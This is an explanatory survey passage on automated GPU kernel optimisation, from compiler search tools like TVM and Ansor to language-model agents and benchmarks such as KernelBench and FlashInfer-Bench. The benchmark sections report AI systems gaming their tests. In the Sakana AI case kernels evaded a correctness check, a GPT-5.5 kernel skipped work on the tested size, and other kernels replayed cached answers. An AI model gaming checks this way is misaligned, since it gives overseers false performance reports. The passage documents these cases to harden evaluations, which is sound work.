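A schedule specifies the order of a kernel's loops, the tile sizes and which parts run in parallel. Changing it affects the speed but not the mathematical result. Even one matrix multiplication has a huge number of schedules. The example from the first section has loops of length 1,024, 2,048 and 512. A common structure for ordinary processors splits the first two loops into four levels of tiles and the third into two. There are 286 ways to write 1,024 as a product of four factors, 364 ways to do the same for 2,048, and 10 ways to write 512 as a product of two. That makes about 1.04 million combinations of tile sizes alone, which would take 12 days to test at one second each.

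TVM, an open-source compiler by Tianqi Chen and colleagues, dealt with this by training a cost model, a small program that predicts how fast a schedule will run. According to *TVM* (2018), one prediction takes 0.67 milliseconds, so scoring all 1.04 million combinations would take about 12 minutes. The search proposes schedules, ranks them with the cost model, measures the most promising ones on the chip and retrains the cost model on the results. A wrong prediction can make the search miss a good schedule, but it doesn't affect the speeds measured on the chip.

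On an Nvidia Titan X, TVM ran whole networks 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as frameworks that used Nvidia's libraries. The largest gain came from a game-playing network with an unusual 4-by-4 convolution that the libraries handled badly. *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (2018), which describes TVM's search component, AutoTVM, reported that a cost model trained on some operations also speeds up the search for others.

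People still had to write a template for each type of operation, listing the choices that the search could vary. By 2020 TVM contained more than 15,000 lines of these templates. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with a few general rules that generate the outline of a program from its mathematical definition. Ansor then fills in the details at random and improves the resulting programs by evolutionary search, changing tile sizes, combining parts of good programs and keeping the candidates that the cost model rates highest.

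In the Ansor experiments, every search tool could make up to 1,000 measurements per test case. On ten types of operation on an Intel processor, Ansor's programs were 1.1 to 22.5 times as fast as those of the other tools, or tied with the best. On whole networks, they were up to 3.8 times as fast as the best alternative on the Intel processor and up to 1.7 times as fast on an Nvidia V100. When the team restricted Ansor to a search space like that of the manual templates, its programs became much slower. A good share of the gain therefore came from people finding a better way to describe the search space.

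In a test on 5,000 programs, Ansor's cost model picked the faster of two programs 85% of the time and identified 62% of the 30 fastest. It did little better than chance on programs in which most decisions had not yet been made, which is why Ansor only compares complete programs.

One of the ten operations was the convolution from capsule networks, Hooker's example of an idea that may have lost the hardware lottery. Ansor found a fast program for it on an ordinary processor without a manual template, which supports the hope that automation can make unusual designs easier to try. But Ansor couldn't make good use of the matrix units on Nvidia's GPUs, and all its tests used 32-bit arithmetic, so its results don't show that it could compete with a kernel like FlashAttention on a modern accelerator.

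Researchers still use this family of tools. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) uses MetaSchedule, TVM's newer search tool, as a baseline for kernels that language models write for small devices. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) compares a new learned evaluator with Ansor and shows that better predictions can still replace many measurements. With about 1,000 measurements, the new method nearly matched the average result Ansor reached with 10,240, and it did at least as well on about half of the test cases.

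### Searching for the accelerator too

Hardware-aware architecture search explores choices such as layer types and widths to find a neural network that is both accurate and fast on a particular chip. Counting operations is a poor substitute for measuring speed. Depthwise-separable convolutions, for example, need eight to nine times less arithmetic than ordinary ones, but their depthwise part can use at most 9 of the 128 rows in a TPU's multiplier grid. Google's EfficientNet relies on them, while its successor, EfficientNet-X, uses ordinary convolutions in some layers and is both more accurate and faster.

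Some researchers extended the search to the network and the accelerator together. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system called FAST, which instead keeps the network fixed and searches over the chip and its software. Two of its designers, Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, also led the work on AlphaChip, which arranges circuits on a chip.

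FAST describes a chip with 16 parameters, such as the size of the multiplier grids and the amount of on-chip memory. These allow about 10¹³ designs, or up to 10²³⁰⁰ combinations once the schedules and the choices of which data to keep on the chip are included. The main experiments maximised performance per watt of peak power. Each ran 5,000 trials, in which a general-purpose optimiser proposed a chip and a simulator estimated how fast it would run the network. A trial took between 10 minutes and 2 hours, so one experiment needed roughly 830 to 10,000 hours of simulation and examined about one in every two billion possible chips.

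FAST's designs for single networks delivered on average 3.7 times the performance per watt of a simulated TPU v3 on the same manufacturing process, and one design for five networks delivered 2.4 times. The gain was 6.4 times for EfficientNet, which was poorly suited to the TPU, but only 2.7 times for the language model BERT.

The roofline explains one of the EfficientNet designs. The design replaced the TPU's grids of 128 by 128 multipliers with 64 smaller grids of 32 by 32, which fit the network better. It had half the TPU's memory bandwidth, but its 128 MB on-chip memory could hold much of the data. This raised the network's operations per byte from 63 to 383, above the new chip's ridge point of 292. When the team removed the software that decides which data to keep in the on-chip memory, the chip lost more than half of its advantage, so a search over the hardware alone would have undervalued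 the large memory.

FAST's results are estimates for chips that the team didn't build. The simulator was within about 8% on average of measurements from the TPU v3, an existing chip, but nobody could check its accuracy on the new designs in the same way. The comparison with the TPU v3 also favours FAST, because FAST's chips only run trained models, while the TPU v3 can also train them across thousands of chips. A chip designed for one network is a risky investment, because a company might come to prefer a different network before it has deployed the 2,164 to 3,534 chips that Zhang and colleagues estimated it would need to break even.

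### Language models inside the search

Language models can take over proposing candidates while the compiler and cost model stay the same. In *REASONING COMPILER*, Tang, Priebe and colleagues (2025) added OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to MetaSchedule in this way. The model receives the current program, its two previous versions, the changes that led to them and their predicted speeds, and suggests the next change from a fixed list. If that change is invalid, the system picks a valid one at random. A tree search decides which version to work on next, balancing versions that have scored well against those it has rarely tried.

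Tang and colleagues tested the system on five layers from well-known models and five types of processor. They report an average speedup of 5.0 times with 5.8 times fewer samples than TVM's evolutionary search, and 10.8 times better sample efficiency. The 5.0 speedup is evidently measured against a baseline other than TVM. If sample efficiency means speedup per sample, the figures imply code roughly 1.9 times as fast as TVM's, which is still a substantial gain. But all five processors were CPUs, and the sample counts exclude the time and cost of calling the language model.

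*Prior Knowledge or Search?*, by Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), reports less favourable results for language models. They gave three open-weight models 200 kernel problems in TVM's own low-level language, with up to five rounds of feedback, and compared the results with MetaSchedule's on Nvidia A100s. The two approaches performed roughly equally at the problems' standard sizes, but MetaSchedule did better on 65 to 71% of the kernels at much smaller, less common sizes. MetaSchedule ran at its default settings, not with a budget equal to the models', so the comparison doesn't show which method is more efficient.

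Redko and colleagues think the models rely on patterns from their training data. In a separate test with Nvidia's CUDA language, the models used nearly the same tile sizes regardless of problem size, and three settings accounted for up to 78% of their matrix multiplication kernels. These fixed choices made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than kernels with the best settings. Feedback also worked better in CUDA, the more familiar language. Over five rounds, the share of working kernels generally rose in CUDA but fell in TVM's language.

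The study did use equal budgets in a simpler test, which gave each method 50 trials to find the lowest point of an unknown function. On average, the three language models beat CMA-ES, a standard search method, on 82 of 100 functions with many low points. They lost on 60 of 100 problems based on physical systems, where good solutions were isolated and the search had to explore more widely. The models usually stayed close to the best point they had found. Stronger closed models might do better, but the test suggests that Tang and colleagues' design makes sense because the tree search supplies the exploration.

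Restricting the model to a compiler's list of changes also helps with correctness. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model suggests changes to a program's loops, and the Tiramisu compiler checks that each change is legal before applying it. An agent that writes kernel code from scratch has more freedom but lacks this guarantee.

Most of these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged, so whatever it learns from one search is lost before the next. TVM's cost model, by contrast, improves with every batch of measurements. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) tries to give a language model the same advantage. It trains a small model on schedules that earlier searches found, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards based on running the resulting programs.

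## Controlled tests of language models writing kernels

The search tools in the previous section could only choose among options that people had listed. A language model can write the whole kernel, so it can try designs that no template contains. It can also write code that is wrong or slow, or that only appears to do the calculation. From 2025, researchers tested how well language models write kernels on fixed sets of problems. The early scores were low, and some of the most impressive speedups were false. By October 2026, the best model was writing kernels that ran faster, on average, than those written by experts on a benchmark drawn from widely used AI software.

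### The loop

AutoKernel, the open-source system by Jaber and Jaber, is a plain example of how these agents work. They adapted its loop from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's experiment in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script. AutoKernel goes through these steps:

1. **Profile the model.** The system runs the model and records how long the GPU spends in each kernel and on what sizes of input.
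2. **Choose a kernel.** It uses Amdahl's law to rank the kernels by how much a speedup of each would help the whole model.
3. **Write a candidate.** The agent edits a single file. Its instructions list techniques in six groups, with a typical gain for most of them, such as 10 to 50% for tile sizes and 5 to 15% for features of a particular chip.
4. **Compile it.** This takes one to five seconds for a kernel in Triton.
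5. **Test correctness.** The test program tries one small input, then 8 to 10 sizes in three number formats, then inputs that tend to cause numerical trouble. It repeats one calculation three times and requires identical bits. Finally it tries awkward sizes such as 1,023, which don't divide evenly into tiles.
6. **Time it.** The program measures speed only if all the tests pass.
7. **Read the measurements.** The agent sees the history of its attempts and how close the kernel is to its roofline. Many other systems also give it a detailed profile, which can show, for instance, that the arithmetic units were waiting for memory.
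8. **Keep or discard.** A faster kernel becomes the new starting point. The system moves on to another kernel after five failures in a row, two hours of work, a doubling of speed, or 90% of the chip's peak.

Jaber and Jaber timed AutoKernel's Triton kernels on an H100 against two baselines in PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write models. The first was ordinary PyTorch, which runs each operation as a separate kernel, and the second was `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, which can fuse operations. At the largest size tested, the kernel for RMSNorm (a step that rescales activations) was 5.3 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch and 2.8 times as fast as the compiled version. It used 83% of the chip's memory bandwidth, which leaves little room for further speedup.

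AutoKernel did much worse on matrix multiplication. For matrices 8,192 wide, its version took 5.8 milliseconds, while PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's library, took 1.7. Since matrix multiplication takes up most of a large model's running time, a user would do better to keep Nvidia's version and replace only the smaller operations. If those take 20% of the time and become three times faster, the whole model runs about 15% faster.

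These figures may not measure the agent's contribution at all. Jaber and Jaber label the timed kernels "starters", their name for the versions the system supplies before the agent begins work.

### Search, teams and training

A loop that keeps only its best kernel can get stuck, because a good design is sometimes slower until a second change makes it faster. Evolutionary search, which Ansor used for schedules, deals with this by keeping a varied population of programs. In newer systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model alters and combines these programs.

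Tree search, which Tang and colleagues combined with TVM, keeps every working version as a branch to which the agent can return. Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Forge*, choose which branch to develop by computing a score for each candidate:

score = best time found on that branch − C × √(log(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to the candidate)

The program follows the branch with the lowest score. The second term lowers the scores of branches the program has rarely tried, and C sets the size of this reduction.

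Kernel Forge captures operations from a complete model, along with their real inputs, and uses PyTorch's own kernel wherever its agent finds nothing faster. With 50 rounds per kernel on Nvidia's small GB10 GPU, it beat ordinary PyTorch on 14 kernels from four models. The largest speedup was 2.83 times, for a softmax in the Gemma 4 E2B language model. Brodsky and colleagues warn that a kernel passing their check is known to work only for inputs like the captured ones.

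Other systems divide the work among several agents. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, STARK has separate stages for planning, coding and debugging, while CudaForge pairs a coder with a judge that reads hardware measurements. Such agents can work in parallel, and a reviewer that didn't write the code may catch a mistake that the writer keeps repeating.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by rewarding it for kernels that are correct and fast. Early in training, nearly all of the model's kernels fail and earn no reward. AutoTriton therefore also rewards the structure of the code, and Kevin gives earlier attempts part of the reward for a good final kernel they led to. The learned skills carry over to new problems. But if the test is flawed, kernels that exploit the flaws are also rewarded, which can teach the model to exploit them.

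### KernelBench

The standard test is KernelBench, which Anne Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025. It has 250 problems, each a short PyTorch program that the model must replace with faster code. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations that benefit from fusion, and 50 whole networks.

The main measure is fast_p:

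fast_p = problems with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline ÷ all problems

Suppose a model attempts four problems. One kernel is wrong, and the others run at 0.8, 1.5 and 2.4 times the baseline's speed. Then fast_0 is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. Since fast_1 counts a kernel that is 1% faster the same as one that is ten times faster, researchers often report an average speedup too. A few very large speedups can raise an arithmetic mean much more than a geometric mean. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists KernelBlaster, an agent that stores its experience in a database, with an arithmetic mean of 10.2 on Level 2 and a geometric mean of 2.6.

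In the original tests, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems when given one attempt at each. In February 2025, the evaluation group METR showed that models produced considerably better kernels with more attempts and more computing power.

Specialised systems have since scored at or near the maximum. On Level 2, LLM4LLM lists a fast_1 of 100% for two multi-agent systems, STARK and KernelSkill, on A100s, and 96 to 98% for CUDA-L1, which uses reinforcement learning. Jaber and Jaber report that CUDA Agent beat even `torch.compile` on every problem in Levels 1 and 2 and on 92% of Level 3. Some systems do less well when a larger speedup is required. QiMeng-Kernel beat PyTorch on 86% of Level 2 problems on an H100 but was more than twice as fast on only 12%.

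The figures for different systems aren't strictly comparable. For instance, KernelBlaster's listed fast_1 is 85%, although only 81% of its kernels passed the correctness test. As defined above, fast_1 can't exceed the share of correct kernels, so the two percentages must cover different sets of problems. A larger doubt is whether kernels scored as "correct" and "faster than PyTorch" really are.

### The Sakana AI case

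In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that used evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. Sakana reported that the kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Within days, outside programmers who reran the code found that some kernels were wrong and that at least one with a very large reported speedup was slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and revised its claims.

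LLM4LLM reports that 82% of the system's kernels on KernelBench's second level were correct and 61% were faster than PyTorch, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.21. These results were respectable for the time but well below the original headline claim.

Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana followed in September 2025 with a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under varied conditions and uses language models as an extra check for faulty code. Other groups found that the problem was not limited to one company. One survey of agent benchmarks generated additional tests for KernelBench's first level and concluded that the standard tests had overstated correctness by 31%. KernelBench's developers later released a version with larger problems and more varied random inputs.

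### What a fairer baseline did to the scores

Two weaknesses remained, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of each.

One problem was the baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Changing one setting makes it use the GPU's matrix units instead, which gives up to eight times the throughput with a small loss of precision. A generated kernel that used the matrix units could therefore look like a breakthrough, even though any programmer could have had the same gain from one line of code.

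The other was the test data, which KernelBench drew from random numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel could pass without handling negative or large values. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for an operation that changes only negative numbers. The kernel skipped the calculation on the tested size, passed, and scored a speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1.

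In a May 2026 test on an Nvidia H200, seven models each wrote five independent kernels per problem without feedback, and each model's fastest correct kernel counted. GPT-5.5 did best, and the table gives its geometric mean speedup.

| Problems | Original test | Original test with one correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 |
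| Level 2, chains | 1.67 | 0.88 (faster baseline) | 0.85 |
| All levels | 1.43 | – | 0.88 |

The weak baseline accounts for nearly all of the drop on Level 2, where matrix multiplication and convolution take most of the time. The baseline alone affected 21% of all problems, and the hidden inputs alone affected 12%. With both corrections, none of the seven models matched PyTorch's average speed, although GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch's on 53% of problems. More than a quarter of GPT-5.5's kernels also needed more memory than PyTorch's.

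The corrected figures understate what the same models could do with better support. Models that can compile, measure and revise usually write faster kernels than models that answer once. When Zhang and colleagues switched to 16-bit arithmetic, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units automatically, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on Level 2. But they kept ordinary PyTorch as the baseline, and `torch.compile` would have been harder to beat on problems where fusion helps.

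Most of the remaining speedups seem real. Two language models examined the 453 kernels that still ran faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. Manual review found that four of these were exploits and two were legitimate optimisations for a fixed size.

### FlashInfer-Bench

KernelBench's problems are simplified versions of what a deployed model runs. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its workloads from three open-weight language models, including DeepSeek-V3, running on real chatbot prompts. The researchers recorded the operations the models ran and their input sizes, and kept about 50 workloads for each task.

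Their test program checks different kernels in different ways. Most must match a reference answer at every position, within a tolerance. For low-precision arithmetic the rule can be looser, for example that 95% of the values must match. Kernels that choose the next token at random have no single right answer, so the program runs them many times and compares the observed frequencies f with the correct probabilities q:

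distance = ½ × sum of |f − q| over all tokens

If a kernel should pick two tokens equally often but picks one 60% of the time and the other 40%, the distance is 0.1. A kernel fails if it ever picks a forbidden token or if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Timing needs similar care. Another program on the same GPU can slow a kernel down, the chip's clock speed varies with its power limits, and the data for a repeated run may already be in a cache. FlashInfer-Bench locks the GPU during each measurement, does several untimed runs first, and then averages the timed runs. It can also run each kernel in a separate process, so that the kernel can't read answers that an earlier program left in memory.

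On an early leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest share of correct kernels, 83.9%, ahead of o3 with 71.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 48.8%. But Gemini ranked first for kernels that were both correct and at least 95% as fast as the baseline. Most failures were compilation errors. Models usually wrote faster kernels in Triton, which hides much of the hardware, than in CUDA, which gives skilled programmers more control.

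### The MLSys 2026 contest

The benchmark became the basis of a contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems. Entrants wrote kernels for Nvidia's B200 in three categories: mixture-of-experts layers, DeepSeek's sparse attention (which processes each token using only the most relevant earlier tokens) and Gated Delta Networks, an alternative to ordinary attention. The baseline was FlashInfer, an open-source library of kernels for serving language models. The score for each task was FlashInfer's time divided by the entrant's time, averaged over all workloads, or zero if any answer was wrong.

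*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a team at Baidu used AI agents to write kernels. In the assisted version, Codex and Claude Code wrote the kernels, while engineers supplied reference code, built the measuring tools and decided which results to keep. When the agents stopped making progress, the engineers switched models, changed the programming language or suggested a new direction. In the autonomous version, an evolutionary agent system searched for kernels without this guidance. The team did its own timing of both versions, on B200 GPUs provided by the cloud computing company Modal. The table gives speed relative to FlashInfer, calculated from average running times rather than by the official scoring rule.

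| Task | Assisted agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 |
| Selecting tokens for sparse attention | 18.05 | 3.81 |
| Gated Delta Network, reading a prompt | 13.70 | 1.03 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Gated Delta Network, generating text | 1.12 | 0.83 |

The assisted kernels were 1.35 to 13 times faster on every task, and two of the autonomous ones were slower than the library. The largest gains came from structural changes. For example, the final kernel for reading a prompt with a Gated Delta Network processes the text in chunks to suit Blackwell's matrix units, instead of choosing among many special cases.

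The comparison probably exaggerates the value of expert direction, because the autonomous system evaluated only 10 to 40 rounds of candidates per task, as many as AutoKernel evaluates in an hour. Shui and colleagues don't report giving the two methods equal budgets, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in effort rather than expertise.

Their speedups also depend heavily on the baseline. The prompt-reading kernel is 13.7 times as fast as FlashInfer's version but about 21,000 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, which is meant to define the right answer, not to be fast. After submitting, the team found that its token-selection kernel occasionally gave a wrong result. The benchmark's default of three random trials had missed the error on some runs. More trials would have caught it, but running them on every candidate would have slowed the search.

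### Kernels without hand-written CUDA

Engineers at Intellifusion, a company in Shenzhen, used AI agents to work on three of the same tasks. Luo, Li and colleagues reported in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (August 2026) that the engineers didn't write, edit or review any of the CUDA code. The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A planner proposed directions, several coders tried them in parallel, a synthesiser merged the best changes, and a profiler measured where the kernels spent their time. When the coders got stuck, a researcher agent searched the web for ideas.

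The work used about 1.9 billion tokens. In the team's local tests on a B200, the speeds relative to the PyTorch reference were:

| Task | FlashInfer | Agents' kernel | Agents' kernel relative to FlashInfer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 47 | 93 | 2.0 | 1.05 billion |
| Selecting tokens | 52 | 1,101 | 21 | 414 million |
| Sparse attention | 10 | 181 | 18 | 427 million |

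In the contest's official evaluation, the mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer. The top entry in the category for assisted agents scored 1.68. This result is stronger evidence than the local timings, and it suggests that people don't have to write or read kernel code to get a competitive kernel.

Much of the speedup of 1,101 times comes from a legitimate shortcut. The task is to pick the 2,048 most relevant tokens. If a text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the right answer is all of them, so the agents' kernel skips the scoring, while the PyTorch reference calculates the scores anyway. The shortcut fully covered 69 of the 128 workloads. In early runs on a different task, Luo and colleagues also saw false speedups of more than 1,000 times, from kernels that stored their answers and returned them when the benchmark repeated the same input. They then forbade any optimisation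 that relied on such repetition.

Luo and colleagues write that the agents kept making small adjustments after progress had stopped, overlooked useful reference code, and sometimes threw out a good change because an unrelated bug had appeared at the same time. The engineers stepped in by demanding bolder changes or pointing to an example, so the setup wasn't autonomous in the sense of Baidu's second method. Luo and colleagues conclude that stepping in this way takes some knowledge of the field but not always deep expertise in CUDA. In both projects, people had to notice when the search had stopped making progress.

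### A benchmark from production traffic

The contest covered five tasks, but a company that serves many models runs a much wider mixture of operations. To measure this mixture, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic on Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators for *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* Their benchmark, Atrex-Bench, has 30 operations in 440 sizes. Five operations account for 64% of the weighted GPU time, and the main attention operation alone accounts for 36%.

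The score compares each kernel with its roofline instead of with other software:

score = sum over operations of (share of GPU time × roofline time ÷ kernel's time)

The calculation uses each operation's median over the sizes at which the kernel works. An operation counts as zero if the agent produces no correct kernel for it, so an agent that failed at the main attention operation could score at most 0.64.

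Yang and colleagues ran six agents on an accelerator they identify only as not made by Nvidia, and required them to use FlyDSL, a kernel language the models had probably seen little of in training. This tests whether a model can learn from documentation, but the results are a poor guide to how well the models write CUDA.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.107 (about 11% of the roofline), and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 0.059. Both wrote correct kernels for more than 90% of the sizes. Relative to the kernels Alibaba had in use, the median speed was 0.99 times for Opus 4.7's kernels and 0.85 times for GPT-5.5's.

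An agent can almost match the production software and still be at 6% of the roofline because the two measures weight operations differently. The comparison with production treats all operations equally and leaves out those that failed, while the roofline score gives most weight to attention and large matrix multiplications. Opus 4.7 had a median of 21% of the roofline on the simpler memory-bound operations, but reached only 0.9% on compute-bound ones, where GPT-5.5 reached 7.4%. The agents were weakest at scheduling data movement and arithmetic carefully enough to keep a chip's matrix units busy.

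Agents could also score well on correctness while writing little code of their own, because many of their "kernels" called existing PyTorch or vendor code. Kimi K2.6 fully solved 23 operations, but its own FlyDSL code accounted for most of the running time on only 10. Writing more tokens didn't reliably lead to more solved operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 6.6 million tokens and fully solved 18 operations, while GPT-5.5 wrote 1.2 million and solved 26.

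Yang and colleagues then gave agents a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 documents on optimisation, and let them repeatedly measure and revise their work. In a small case study, this raised one model's score from 28% to 42% of the roofline. The resulting kernels beat the hand-tuned production versions on both attention operations the team tried. The low scores therefore seem to be due in large part to models not knowing enough about the chip and its language.

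### Amazon's chips

New accelerators pose the same difficulty, since little public code exists for them. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could learn an unfamiliar accelerator, Amazon's Trainium, by experiment. The agents received no expert advice on optimising for it.

AccelOpt keeps several of the best kernels at a time, a method called beam search. For each of B kernels, a planner reads the kernel's profile and proposes N changes, and an executor attempts each change K times. That gives B × N × K new kernels per round, from which the system picks the next B. A summariser records what made the fast versions faster than the slow ones, and the planner reads these notes in later rounds.

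In one example, the profile showed that the kernel used 7.8% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and wrote 1.07 GB to memory. The planner found that the code rearranged the same block of data 16 times inside a loop. The executor moved the rearrangement outside the loop, and the summariser recorded the general lesson.

The benchmark had 14 kernels from real models, most of them first generated by Amazon's compiler. AccelOpt raised their average throughput from 49% to 61% of peak on Trainium 1 and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. Percentages of peak are easier to interpret than speedups because they also show how much room for improvement remains. On Trainium 1, open-weight models improved the kernels about as much as Claude Sonnet 4 did, at one twenty-sixth of the cost.

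Beam search worked better than sampling many kernels independently. The notes helped the system find good kernels with fewer samples, but with enough samples the best kernel was about as good without them.

AccelOpt has done less well on Nvidia hardware. *KLineage* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five demanding operations on each of two GPUs, with a budget of $10 per operation. AccelOpt reached 0.54 times the speed of the vendor's kernels and produced nothing correct in two of the ten cases. The vendor's kernels were a much harder baseline to beat than compiler output.

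KLineage learns from expert kernels by having an agent remove one optimisation at a time, testing the code after every step. Reversing the steps gives a path from a simple kernel to the expert one, with a record of what had to be true before each optimisation could work. Building a library of 52 such lessons for the H100 cost $131. With a library built for each GPU, an agent wrote correct kernels in all ten cases, and they were on average 1.12 times as fast as the vendor's. This test is partly circular, because the lessons came from expert kernels for the same operations. But the lessons were more useful than finished examples on five new H100 operations, where the agent's kernels were 1.73 times as fast as those of an agent that could read the experts' source code.

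### How much expert advice still adds

*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) measured the value of expert advice more directly. The benchmark has 26 tasks in 85 configurations, drawn from software such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. Five models attempted every task twice on B200s, once with a description of the expert's design and once without, with up to 350 turns per attempt. The description covered the mathematical idea, data movement and low-level techniques, but included no expert code or settings.

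One task shows what such advice can contain. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, repeatedly updates a matrix X that is 4,096 by 11,008. In each of five steps it computes

R = XXᵀ, then X_new = (aI + bR + cR²)X

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix, and a, b and c are fixed numbers for that step. Done directly, this takes ten multiplications that involve the large rectangular matrix. But the bracket is only 4,096 by 4,096. The expert design multiplies the brackets of successive steps together, updates R without going back to X, and applies the combined result to X once after two steps and once at the end. It recomputes R from X in between to limit rounding errors. That leaves four large multiplications, at the price of more small ones.

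Such changes can make a kernel faster than the roofline calculated for the original program, because the new version does less work. This happened with some kernels on Muon, so Li and colleagues didn't score kernels against a roofline. They measured speed relative to the first correct kernels by Claude Fable 5, which scored 1, and took the geometric mean over all tasks, counting each failed task as 0.5.

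| | Without advice | With advice | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 19% |
| Expert kernels | 2.33 | – | – |

On D2K-Bench, GPT-6-Astra without advice wrote kernels that were 15% faster than the experts', and with advice its kernels were 43% faster. No other model beat the experts without advice, though Opus 4.8 nearly matched them with it. A few months earlier, the best agents on Atrex-Bench had not matched production kernels. The two benchmarks differ in hardware and language, so the change can't all be due to better models. But all the models on D2K-Bench were tested under the same conditions, and GPT-6-Astra's kernels were about twice as fast as the next model's.

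Advice helped the mid-ranked models most. GPT-6-Astra probably found many of the designs without it, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 often couldn't turn a good description into fast code, although they made fewer mistakes with advice. Across all five models, the number of correct submissions rose from 121 to 128 out of 130 with advice. Li and colleagues also gave the three strongest models the advice in stages, and the mathematical idea brought the largest average gain. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Sol gained more from the low-level techniques than from the description of how data should move.

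The comparison with experts favours the agents in two ways. The agents knew which input sizes the benchmark would measure and could tune for them, whereas a library kernel has to serve many users. The software behind the expert kernels is also public, so the models may have learned some of its designs in training. Even so, an agent that turns a plain PyTorch program into a kernel faster than the established one has done work that companies have paid specialists to do. People still chose the operations, wrote the reference programs and built tests strict enough to reject false speedups.

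## Tests in which agents speed up whole training runs

A test program can check a new kernel in seconds by comparing its output with a known correct result. Researchers can't check a change to a whole training loop this way, because the change can alter what the model learns. They instead measure the validation loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. A better loop reaches the same loss in less time, or a lower loss in the same time.

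This check is weaker and takes more chip time. Two models with the same loss can differ in other ways. The loss also varies between runs of the same code, because each run starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. An agent that tries many changes and keeps those with the best scores will keep some that scored well by chance. If it tries 100 useless changes once each, the best will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the original. Repeating each run reduces this problem but takes even more chip time. Hundreds of trials are also practical only on small models, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

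### Throughput and learning efficiency

The time a training run needs depends on two numbers:

training time = tokens needed to reach the target loss ÷ tokens processed per second

A better kernel raises throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. A better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) can raise learning efficiency, so that the model needs fewer tokens. The total speedup is the product of the two gains:

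total speedup = (new tokens per second ÷ old tokens per second) × (old tokens needed ÷ new tokens needed)

Suppose a training run needs 3 billion tokens and processes 1 million per second, so it takes 3,000 seconds. If an agent raises throughput to 1.2 million tokens per second and cuts the tokens needed to 2.4 billion, the run takes 2,000 seconds. It is 1.5 times as fast, which is the 1.2-fold gain from higher throughput multiplied by the 1.25-fold gain from needing fewer tokens.

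A change that improves either throughput or learning per token can also worsen the other. If a new optimiser needs 20% fewer tokens but lowers throughput by 10%, the speedup is 1.25 × 0.9, or about 1.13. Low-precision arithmetic raises throughput, but the rounding may slow learning. By contrast, the faster kernel that shortened the training of Google's Gemini improved throughput alone.

### Autoresearch

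Karpathy's autoresearch, from which AutoKernel took its loop, tests both kinds of change at once. A person writes instructions in plain English, and the agent may edit one file of about 630 lines. According to Data Science Dojo, in each cycle the agent reads the instructions and the code, chooses a change, trains a small model for five minutes, and checks the validation score and peak memory use. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise reverts it.

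According to Garry's List, every run gets exactly five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, which allows fair comparisons between models with different vocabularies. A change that slows down each step is kept only if the model learns enough extra from each token to compensate. But the fixed time limit makes the results specific to the machine used, since a faster GPU would process more tokens in five minutes and different changes might work best on it. The limit probably also favours changes that help early in training.

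In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy had left an agent running for two days, in which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. (One GPU would need about 58 hours for 700 five-minute runs, so either the two days are approximate or the agent had more hardware or shorter runs.)

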